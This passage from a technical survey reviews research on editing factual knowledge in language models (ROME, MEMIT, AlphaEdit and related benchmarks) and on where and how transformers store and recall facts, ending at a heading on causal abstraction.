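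Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% (for example, by calling the answer unknown), and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. This looks more like disruption than an old fact remaining stored elsewhere. But the figures understate how often the old fact remains, because the old answer is correct in the tests of relation specificity and so never counts as a failure.

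RippleEdits scores are also hard to compare between methods, because each method is scored only on the edits it made successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies the benchmark to 100 edits about popular subjects, and between 18 and 99 of them succeed, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could therefore seem to handle the consequences of its edits well.

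### Questions that combine several facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. Each question combines two to four facts, at least one of them edited. The model gets three wordings of each question and needs to answer only one correctly.

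After ROME edited GPT-J, the model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts. It was also tested on questions that require combining a chain of facts. For 84.6% of these questions, it could recall every fact in the chain separately, but it answered only 7.4% of them correctly. The original model answered 40.5% correctly using the old facts. If the edited model combined facts as well as the original did, it would be expected to answer about 34% (0.846 × 40.5). For real changes in the world, such as new heads of government, accuracy on the combined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%, even though the model recalled every edited fact.

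Part of the explanation may be that the question doesn't name the edited subject. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Suppose that WALL-E's creator works at the University of Glasgow, and that an edit has moved the university to Beijing. Because the question doesn't mention the university, the model may never compute the key that should trigger the edit. If the model writes out its intermediate steps, it produces the university's name and can then read it. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, ROME's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 19.9%. That is about half of the original model's 39.5% under the same conditions, so the missing name can't be the whole explanation.

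MQuAKE also introduces MeLLo, a system that keeps new facts in an external list. The unedited model breaks each question into steps and checks each answer against the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo's accuracy was 38.9%, almost as high as the original model's on the old facts. New facts are therefore not especially hard to combine when the model can read them.

The fall from 40.5% to 7.4% may still exaggerate how poorly the model combines an edited fact with other facts. GPT-J could have learnt some of the original answers directly, from sentences that describe someone as the prime minister's wife, rather than by combining who is prime minister with who that person married. Editing who is prime minister would not change those directly learnt answers, even if the edit replaced the intended fact perfectly.

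### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, studied the leakage into unrelated text, which they call the problem of "loud facts". CounterFact's specificity test can't detect it, because its prompts about neighbouring subjects don't mention the edited one. They therefore put a sentence stating the edit in front of each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model still prefers the right answer for the neighbour ("French") to the edited one ("English"):

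| Method | GPT-2 XL, original test | GPT-2 XL, with the added sentence | GPT-J, original test | GPT-J, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse with the added sentence, probably because it puts the wrong answer just before the question. But in GPT-2 XL, the added sentence lowers the unedited model's score by 26 points and the ROME-edited model's by 62. ROME, nearly the best method on the original test, is the worst on the new one.

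Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each edit shifts the model's whole distribution over next words. The added sentence made this shift about 22 times as large for ROME in GPT-2 XL, but only about a third larger for constrained fine-tuning.

ROME makes such leakage likely because attention can copy the new vector from the subject's name into any later sentence where a place or a language is expected. The test doesn't isolate this route because the added sentence contains both the subject and the new answer. A sentence with only the subject, like the informal remark about the Louvre, would isolate it.

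### Many edits in a row

Side effects can also accumulate until the model stops working. The comparison with MEMIT showed that ROME begins to fail after a few dozen consecutive edits, but a programming error seems to have caused part of that failure. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that a single "disabling" edit could ruin a model immediately, and they traced such edits to the original implementation of ROME.

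ROME's published code mixed two versions of the subject's key in one formula, one averaged over random preceding texts and one without any preceding text. The formula divides by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, which is always positive if both k∗ are the same vector. If they differ, the divisor can come close to zero and make the edit enormous. In the two-dimensional example of ROME, C⁻¹k∗ was (4/3, −2/3). With (0.5, 1) as the second key, the divisor would be 4/3 × 0.5 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

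When Gupta and colleagues used one version of the key throughout, the changes to the matrix became orders of magnitude smaller, and GPT-J remained usable after 5,000 consecutive edits. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports a drawback of this fix. For the subjects that had caused collapse, the two versions of the key differ so much that an edit made with the averaged key often fails when no text precedes the prompt. Adding random text to the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but the edits still worked on paraphrased prompts only 16.88% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 32.94% in GPT-J. These edits depend heavily on one particular vector for the subject, as we would expect under the second reading.

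AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent damage by restricting which changes an edit can make. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, AlphaEdit constructs a projection P with PK₀ = 0 and allows only changes of the form ΔP. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the matrix returns exactly what it did before for every protected key. Suppose that W is the identity matrix and all protected keys are multiples of (1, 0). P then erases the first entry of a key and keeps the second. To make the key (1, 1) return (0, 1), the edit can use only the second entry, and the new matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). It still returns (1, 0) for (1, 0).

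In practice the guarantee is approximate. ROME's formula requires C to be invertible, which means the sampled keys cover every direction. AlphaEdit needs directions they don't cover, so it treats those in which the keys barely vary as uncovered. The guarantee also doesn't apply to keys outside the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100. The scores are CounterFact comparisons between the old and new answers:

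| Edits | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Llama 3 8B, specificity | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 97.8 | 62.2 |

At 2,000 edits, the results match the original paper, but specificity in Llama 3 8B has already fallen by 20 points. At 5,000 edits, both models do no better than chance. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 is strange, since further edits shouldn't repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation, and the collapse at 5,000 could be an artifact too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is more convincing evidence of damage. It fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. The model's ability to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless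 ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the edit. The Phi-3 failure is weaker evidence about editing, because the evaluation was near chance before any edit and could hardly distinguish "Paris" from "Berlin".

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation of collapse. If each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones, the upper bound on the size of the edited weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Protecting the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, reduces this to logarithmic growth. The paper's method keeps the bound constant by updating the weights so that they always equal the result of making all the edits at once from the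 original weights. With one edit at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. With the new method, Qwen3-8B recalled 91.3% of 10,000 edits, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% at the end.

All these methods edited the same early layers, so the difference in how long the models worked before collapsing comes from how the edits accumulated. Collapse therefore isn't evidence that the methods edited the wrong layers.

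### Scores and written text

Liu and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most likely output, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's comparison of the old and new answers. On Qwen3-8B, 98.8% of the first 1,000 CounterFact edits passed on the original prompt, but only 54.4% passed on paraphrases.

Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text when generating freely, although their comparison scores matched those of the original paper. They found a probable fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether AlphaEdit had damaged the models or the code had another fault. Until this is resolved, high efficacy after thousands of edits shouldn't count as proof that a model is still usable.

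### Would the original fact have passed?

ROME's edits mostly left the consequences of the edited fact unchanged. A critic of the storage claim could conclude that the edit missed the stored fact and added something alongside it, but this assumes that facts stored by ordinary training pass the same tests.

When a fact is edited, the reversed statement of it often doesn't change. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each worded 30 ways. When asked for the name that matched a description, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first. It was almost never right for facts it had seen only with the name first, and it gave the right name no higher probability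 than a random one. Larger models, more data and more wordings didn't help.

Edited models also often fail to recall a new fact in reverse. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested nine editing methods on cases such as changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England" and then asking for the capital of England. Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the edited direction but 0.88% in reverse. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt reached 51.78% in reverse. Berglund and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 can reverse a statement in its prompt.

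The test by Xu and colleagues is harder than the one with invented facts, because they kept only cases in which the model already knew the competing answer, here London. But if the model learnt "London is the capital of England" and "the capital of England is London" as separate associations, as the reversal curse suggests, an edit could replace one perfectly and leave the other intact. A failed reversal therefore suggests that what people regard as one fact may be two in the model, each with its own location, and doesn't show that the edit missed its target.

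How far this applies to facts learned in pretraining is less certain. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. The gap may just reflect how often each order occurs in its training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They reduce it by also training on reversed text.

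Language models need not store facts in only one direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. A model like GLM would therefore be better for testing edits. If it can reverse facts learned in ordinary training but not edited ones, the reversal curse can't explain the edit's failure.

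The excuse is also weaker for the other failures. The unedited GPT-J combined facts correctly much more often than the edited one, though it may have memorised some of the answers. Before the edits, the models in RippleEdits correctly answered the questions about other relations. These results are evidence against a clean replacement and favour the second reading, although the link also works for aliases and the model gets some of its consequences right.

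The other changes an edit causes don't reveal where the old fact was stored. ROME's new vector could disturb other facts about the subject whether the edited matrix had stored the old fact or the edit only overrode other layers. Cohen and colleagues used the original ROME settings, so their scores don't compare layers. To test location, researchers could plant facts in known weights, then edit them both there and elsewhere, with equal success on the edited prompt. If editing the known weights produced more of the changes that should follow from the new fact, those changes would be evidence of storage.

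## What the middle layers do during recall

A tracing map shows where restoring an activation helps recover the correct answer, but not what the network computes there. The main accounts of this computation differ on how many weights store a fact, and on whether attention only moves the answer or helps to produce it.

### Neurons as keys and values

The idea that MLP modules work as lookup tables is older than causal tracing. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a module's output as a sum over its neurons:

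m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where cᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming vector. The key kᵢ is neuron i's row in W_fc and determines which inputs activate the neuron. The value vᵢ is the neuron's column in W_proj. In ROME, by contrast, a key is the activity pattern of all the neurons in a layer, and a value is the module's whole output.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 randomly chosen neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and they found at least one pattern for every neuron. Neurons in the lower layers responded mainly to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while those from layer 10 upwards responded more to topics, such as television shows.

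To interpret the values, they checked whether the word each vᵢ favoured most was the next word in the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test provides little evidence about facts, though. The word after "Space Needle" is usually something like "is", so a neuron that added "Seattle" at the last token, "le", would count as a failure.

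A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring word for the layer's total output was not the top-scoring word for any single neuron. An MLP can therefore work as a key-value memory without having a separate neuron for each fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents key-value memory as one interpretation of the MLP.

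### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that a fact can be localised to between two and five MLP neurons, typically in the topmost layers. They called these *knowledge neurons*. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested the claim with the same attribution method, which gives each neuron a score for each prompt:

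α = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ

P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is w, P′ is its derivative, and w̄ is the neuron's normal activation. Since the formula changes only one neuron, the integral simplifies to P(w̄) − P(0). The score is therefore the effect of removing the neuron by setting its activation to zero. Showing that the answer becomes less probable when the selected neurons are set to zero partly repeats the test used to select them.

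The small number of neurons is also partly a result of how they were selected. Niu and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remained.

They applied the method to grammar, using BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they found one neuron linked to "these" and "those", and another linked to "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, though they hadn't used these words to find it. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but occurs more often with plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

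Switching off such neurons rarely changed the model's choice. On the four grammar tests they report, the share of correct choices fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues, where editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and data set. A few neurons can therefore shift the probability of an answer while the rest of the network still determines which answer the model gives.

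Niu and colleagues also gave ROME two new tests, symmetry and synonymy. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it named a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". In a larger synonymy test, they made edits such as changing a person's field from philosophy to linguistics, then checked whether the model called the person a linguist. At least 96% of the edits worked on the prompts used to make them, but the scores for symmetry and synonymy were much lower. The symmetry result is weak evidence about storage, because models also fail to reverse facts learned in training. The synonymy result is more informative, since it suggests that ROME's new value is tied to a particular answer word.

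"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". A lookup table could hold both grammatical patterns and facts, so finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. The paper's results do count against the claim that two to five neurons are enough to determine a factual answer.

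### Enrichment and extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) divides recall into three stages. First, early MLP modules add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention heads then extract the answer from the subject's vector.

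*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. The experiments used *attention knockout*, which blocks attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens over a range of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject, even when the prompt puts the relation first.

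"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, as if it came from the last layer. It then measured the share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero at this token lowered the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

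This measure counts related words, which are not always facts about the subject. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The enriched vector may therefore contain loose associations, from which later layers still have to compute the answer. Knockout tests by Choe and colleagues in Qwen and DeepSeek models suggest that the small role of attention may also depend on the model.

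In the last stage, Geva and colleagues looked for layers whose attention output at the final token ranked the model's eventual answer above all other words. In GPT-2 XL, they found at least one such layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the attention cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the subject's most prominent attribute. Extraction still depended on enrichment, since giving the attention modules subject vectors from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half.

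Some of the facts may also be stored in the attention weights. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten words that a head's matrices scored highest for one of the subject's tokens. This is an approximation, since it uses the tokens' initial embeddings rather than the enriched vectors that the head receives. If it is right, these models also store facts outside the middle MLP modules, and late attention does more than carry a finished answer to the end of the prompt.

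### Why an enriched state produces a peak

Restoring one vector can bring back the work of many layers. Suppose that 20 MLP modules at "le" each raise the logit of "Seattle" by 0.2 once later attention has carried their outputs to "downtown". Corruption removes all 20 contributions, which leaves "Seattle" with a probability of 1%. If the contributions simply add up, restoring the modules' outputs has these effects:

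| Restored MLP outputs | Rise in logit | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% |
| One | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Ten neighbouring ones | 2 | 6.9% |
| All 20 | 4 | 35.5% |

No single module matters more than the others, and only groups of modules have a noticeable effect. Meng and colleagues found the same difference between restoring single MLP outputs and restoring groups of ten.

Restoring the residual stream after layer 20 restores the contributions of all 20 layers. Restoring it somewhat earlier can work almost as well, because the remaining modules then compute their usual outputs from a clean input. The effect is weaker in the lowest layers, where the representation of the name is incomplete, and in the highest, where few attention modules remain to pass the information on. We would therefore expect a peak at layer 15 even if the relevant weights were spread evenly over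 all 20 layers.

The experiment with frozen MLP modules is also consistent with several modules each contributing part of a fact. With the later modules frozen, restoring the vector after layer 10 recovers only the first ten contributions, and restoring it at a higher layer recovers more. If one module held the whole fact, the effect would jump at that module's layer. An average over many facts can't distinguish these possibilities, because jumps at different layers for different facts also produce a gradual curve. Curves for individual facts could distinguish them, with enough noise samples to make each curve reliable.

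### Adding up to the answer

In the staged account, the relation helps to select the right attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of this selection happens by addition. They gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component's output directly raised the logits of different words. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

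Four kinds of component contributed at the final token:

- *Subject heads* add attributes of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- *Relation heads* add many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both, by drawing on both parts of the prompt.
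- *MLP modules* at the final token also promote many possible answers, without favouring the right one.

With invented numbers for the Space Needle, the sum could look like this:

| Contribution to the logit | "Seattle" | "1962" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject raises the scores of words associated with the tower, including its city and the year it opened, while the relation raises the scores of city names, including "Seattle" and "Paris". The model predicts "Seattle" because it is the only word whose score is raised by both.

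The additive account can also explain the high rank that Geva and colleagues found for answers in the attention output. A head that always extracts a subject's sport would raise "basketball" from 1,000th place to first without using the relation. Knocking out the relation's tokens, as Geva and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because it removes both any influence the relation may have on what the heads extract and its general boost to cities or countries. A better test keeps the subject and changes the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads then add much the same attributes, although the relation can influence how strongly the heads attend to the subject.

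Causal tracing can't measure the whole sum, because the noise covers only the subject's name. The corrupted run still contains the relation's contribution, so restoring activations at "le" can recover only what depends on the subject. A logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris" also leaves out the relation's contribution, which raises both cities' logits equally.

Subject heads would also help explain why ROME edits change answers to other questions, such as one about the tower's architect. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't test edited models, and they used a small, handwritten set of facts. They also counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's ten most likely words, so their account includes cases where the sum didn't put the right answer first.

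### One fact, several sets of neurons

If a fact had its own neurons, different wordings of the same question should lead to them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They applied three attribution methods to several wordings of each fact and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons selected for more than one wording / neurons selected for any wording

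With a fixed threshold, all three methods classified 42% of the facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. Even the facts they classified as consistent had average scores of only 0.14 to 0.30. So for a typical "localised" fact, at least 70% of the selected neurons were selected for only one wording.

Unstable attribution methods could also produce low scores, but one experiment suggests that at least some of the differences are real. Changing the neurons selected for one wording of an inconsistent fact strongly affected the answer to that wording, while changing those selected for another wording had relatively little effect on it. Chen and colleagues propose that attention helps select which neurons the model uses for a question. They found that strengthening or weakening attention to the relevant words changed the activity of the selected neurons, while doing so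 for other words did not.

These results are compatible with a stable store at the subject. The words after the name can't affect the activations at "le", but the selected neurons can still differ if they act at later tokens, or if later layers use the same activity at "le" differently. Finding out which requires separating the scores by token. If the neurons selected at the last subject token also changed with the words after the name, the model would be using the stored information differently, not looking up different information there.

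A complete account would describe how the neurons turn a name into an attribute. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer this process neuron by neuron. Such an explanation may need to cover large groups of neurons, because the most efficient way to store many facts is to have them share neurons.

### What an MLP can store

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, calculate the weights of an MLP directly from a list of facts. In their definition, an MLP stores a fact if its output for the subject's key has a larger inner product with the vector for the right answer than with that of any other answer. The difference between the two inner products is the *margin*. Their simplest construction is

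MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices A and G are random, and B is a sum with one term per fact, which links the neuron pattern for the subject to the vector for the answer. Every fact therefore shares the same neurons.

If the vectors for subjects and answers are spread evenly across all directions, this construction can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. No other design can improve on this scaling if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Assigning facts to individual neurons is less efficient.

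An MLP module in GPT-2 XL has about 20 million weights, and specifying one of its roughly 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits. If each weight could hold two bits, one module could store about 2.6 million one-token answers. A model therefore doesn't need to spread its facts over many layers just to fit them, and the conjecture that one middle module could hold any given fact is plausible in terms of capacity.

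But a model may not use its capacity in this way. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a memory of examples. For inputs x₁ to x_F with outputs y₁ to y_F,

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

where φ gives the neuron pattern before the last matrix and S is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, which must be invertible. The proof is short: yᵢ equals Bφ(xᵢ), so the sum produces BS, and S cancels. The equation therefore holds for any suitable set of inputs, even if the weights are random. That an MLP can be written as a memory doesn't mean that training has stored facts in it.

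An MLP can also store facts that the transformer around it can't reliably use. When Garcia and colleagues inserted an MLP into a small transformer, the MLP stored every fact as soon as all the margins were positive, but the transformer answered reliably only once the margins were larger. Attention supplies slightly inexact keys, so the MLP has to tolerate errors in them.

In another experiment, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that already held facts about books and their authors, then replaced that MLP with one built for a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, the editing score was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. This shows that a transformer can use an MLP as a replaceable memory when researchers build it that way. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of editing where the facts are, because replacing a whole module allows much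 more change than AlphaEdit does. They leave the extension to pretrained models for future work and cite earlier studies for the claim that such models keep their facts in MLP modules.

Pretrained models also don't necessarily learn new facts best in their middle layers. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on invented facts, updating only the early, middle or late layers. Of the three, late layers worked best and early layers did poorly, but training all layers worked better still. Late layers may do well because they can directly change the output at the final token, so this result doesn't show where the model stores facts it already had. The best place to add a fact again depends on the method.

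### Which accounts fit the tracing data

Restoring a single module has a negligible effect, which is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons or a single MLP module. Backup components would make a module look unimportant when it is removed, but not when it is restored, so they don't explain this result.

Gradual enrichment explains both the residual-stream peak and the larger effects of groups of layers. It is compatible with additive recall, which mainly concerns what happens later, at the final token. The tracing data also can't rule out that attention weights help store facts. If the middle layers supplied only a detailed description of the Space Needle and a later attention head turned this into "Seattle", restoring the description would still bring back the answer.

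To separate these possibilities, a researcher could train a classifier to identify cities from the vector at "le" and test it on landmarks it wasn't trained on. If it succeeded at a layer before the extracting heads, the city would already be available there, as Guo and colleagues found for athletes' sports. But they used only three sports, so a classifier could succeed from general clues about an athlete. A harder test would use landmarks that are alike in everything except their city. The researcher could then swap only the part of the vector that encodes the city and check whether the heads output the new city while other answers about the landmark stay the same. That result would show that the middle layers had supplied the city itself. If the answer changed only when the researcher swapped the whole description of the landmark, the heads would probably be doing part of the lookup.

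## What a claim of storage needs beyond an effect

Restoring the vector at "le" in the corrupted run shows only that the vector was *sufficient* for the answer in that run, if "Seattle" comes back, and removing it from the clean run shows only that it was *necessary* in that run, if the answer is lost. A vector can pass one test and fail the other, as the interactions between attention heads showed. Even if it passes both, its information about the city may have come from any lower layer, and other weights may hold the same fact.

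### What "sufficient" leaves open

A restored vector never produces the answer alone, since the later layers and the rest of the prompt also contribute.

Restoring an activation also doesn't show which property of the vector mattered. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) wrapped arithmetic problems in misleading text that made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B answer wrongly, then replaced the activation at one layer, at the start of the answer, with the activation from an ordinary run. When the misleading text was a puzzle, this recovered the right answer in 47% of cases for Qwen and 39% for Llama. But a matched random vector did nearly as well, within a margin Tai set in advance. The restored activation may therefore have worked mostly by interrupting the effect of the misleading text.

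Tai proves that two models can respond identically to clean activations at every layer and still respond differently to random ones, so tracing more layers with clean activations can't reveal the difference.

A random vector is less likely to bring back "Seattle" than the answer to an arithmetic problem, because the arithmetic problem is still in the prompt, while noise has hidden the Space Needle's name. For facts, a better comparison would be the vector of another landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower. If that vector also made "Seattle" more probable, part of the tracing effect would come from replacing noise with the vector of any ordinary landmark.

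### Lesions in brains and in a microprocessor

Neurologists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from what patients lose after an injury to it. A patient who can still read but no longer recognises faces shows a *single dissociation*. The injured region may be specialised for faces, but recognising faces may also just be harder than reading, so that any injury would affect it first. If another patient, with a different injury, recognises faces but can't read, difficulty alone can't explain both cases. This *double dissociation* suggests that the two abilities depend on at least partly different components. The region injured in the first patient still might not store faces, because it might only pass visual information to the region that does.

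Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such methods on a system whose workings are known, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, while it ran three video games, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, although they perform elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, and no transistor is dedicated to a game. A researcher following the logic of lesion studies might still call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". The game's program is stored in a separate memory, and the processor reads it from there.

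Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite the microprocessor study among works arguing that even unlimited access to a brain would leave researchers far from explaining thought. They point out that researchers already have nearly unlimited access to artificial networks, so better access won't solve the problem there.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a language model that answers without looking anything up has no separate memory, so the fact must be somewhere in its weights. But disabling a layer that only helps to recognise names would also stop the model from answering "Seattle".

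A double dissociation between facts would be better evidence. Suppose that removing one module's output stopped the model from naming the Space Needle's city but not the Eiffel Tower's, and that removing a second module's output had the opposite effect. A general role in processing landmarks couldn't explain this. Each module might still only help the model recognise one of the names, so the experimenter should also test whether the model can recall another property, such as the architect. A map averaged over 1,000 facts can't show any of these patterns.

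### Two causes of one answer

Removal can also miss places that do hold the fact. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains two ways this can happen, using a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed, so removing Suzy's throw doesn't show that it was the cause.

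The same can happen with two MLP modules, A and B, whose weights both hold the Space Needle's city. Let a be 1 if A outputs the city and 0 if it doesn't, let b be the same for B, and let s be the signal for "Seattle" that reaches the end of the prompt:

overdetermination: s = min(1, a + b)

preemption: s = a + (1 − a)b

In the first formula, each module supplies the full signal, and s can't exceed 1. In the second, B's output counts only if A's is missing. Under both formulas, s is 1 when both modules are intact, stays at 1 if the experimenter removes only one, and falls to 0 if the experimenter removes both. Restoring either module in a corrupted run raises s from 0 to 1.

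The two formulas agree for every combination of 0 and 1, so switching the modules on and off and recording only s can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Measuring what B adds in the intact model would distinguish them, because under preemption that contribution, (1 − a)b, is 0. B's weights still hold the city in that case, so a model can store a fact in a place that contributes nothing to its normal answer.

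Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and writes that removing single components would find A but miss B. This is right if B only partly compensates for the loss of A, as the backup heads do. If B compensates completely, as in the formula, removing single components misses both. Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active, and searching over sets of components where possible.

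Exact overdetermination may pose little danger in practice. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, and noted that contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. This describes a factual answer built from many small contributions better than it describes the bottle example.

Effects can also disappear along a causal chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a model component can affect a later component that affects the answer, and still have no effect on the answer itself.

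Mueller found components of this kind in Pythia 70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier search, which kept only components that affected the output, found a late feature for "the next number" but nothing that explained where that feature came from. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead and found earlier features that respond to single numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing sequences. A search for a stored fact could miss the fact's source in the same way if it measures only the probability of the answer.

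### Causal abstraction as a stricter test

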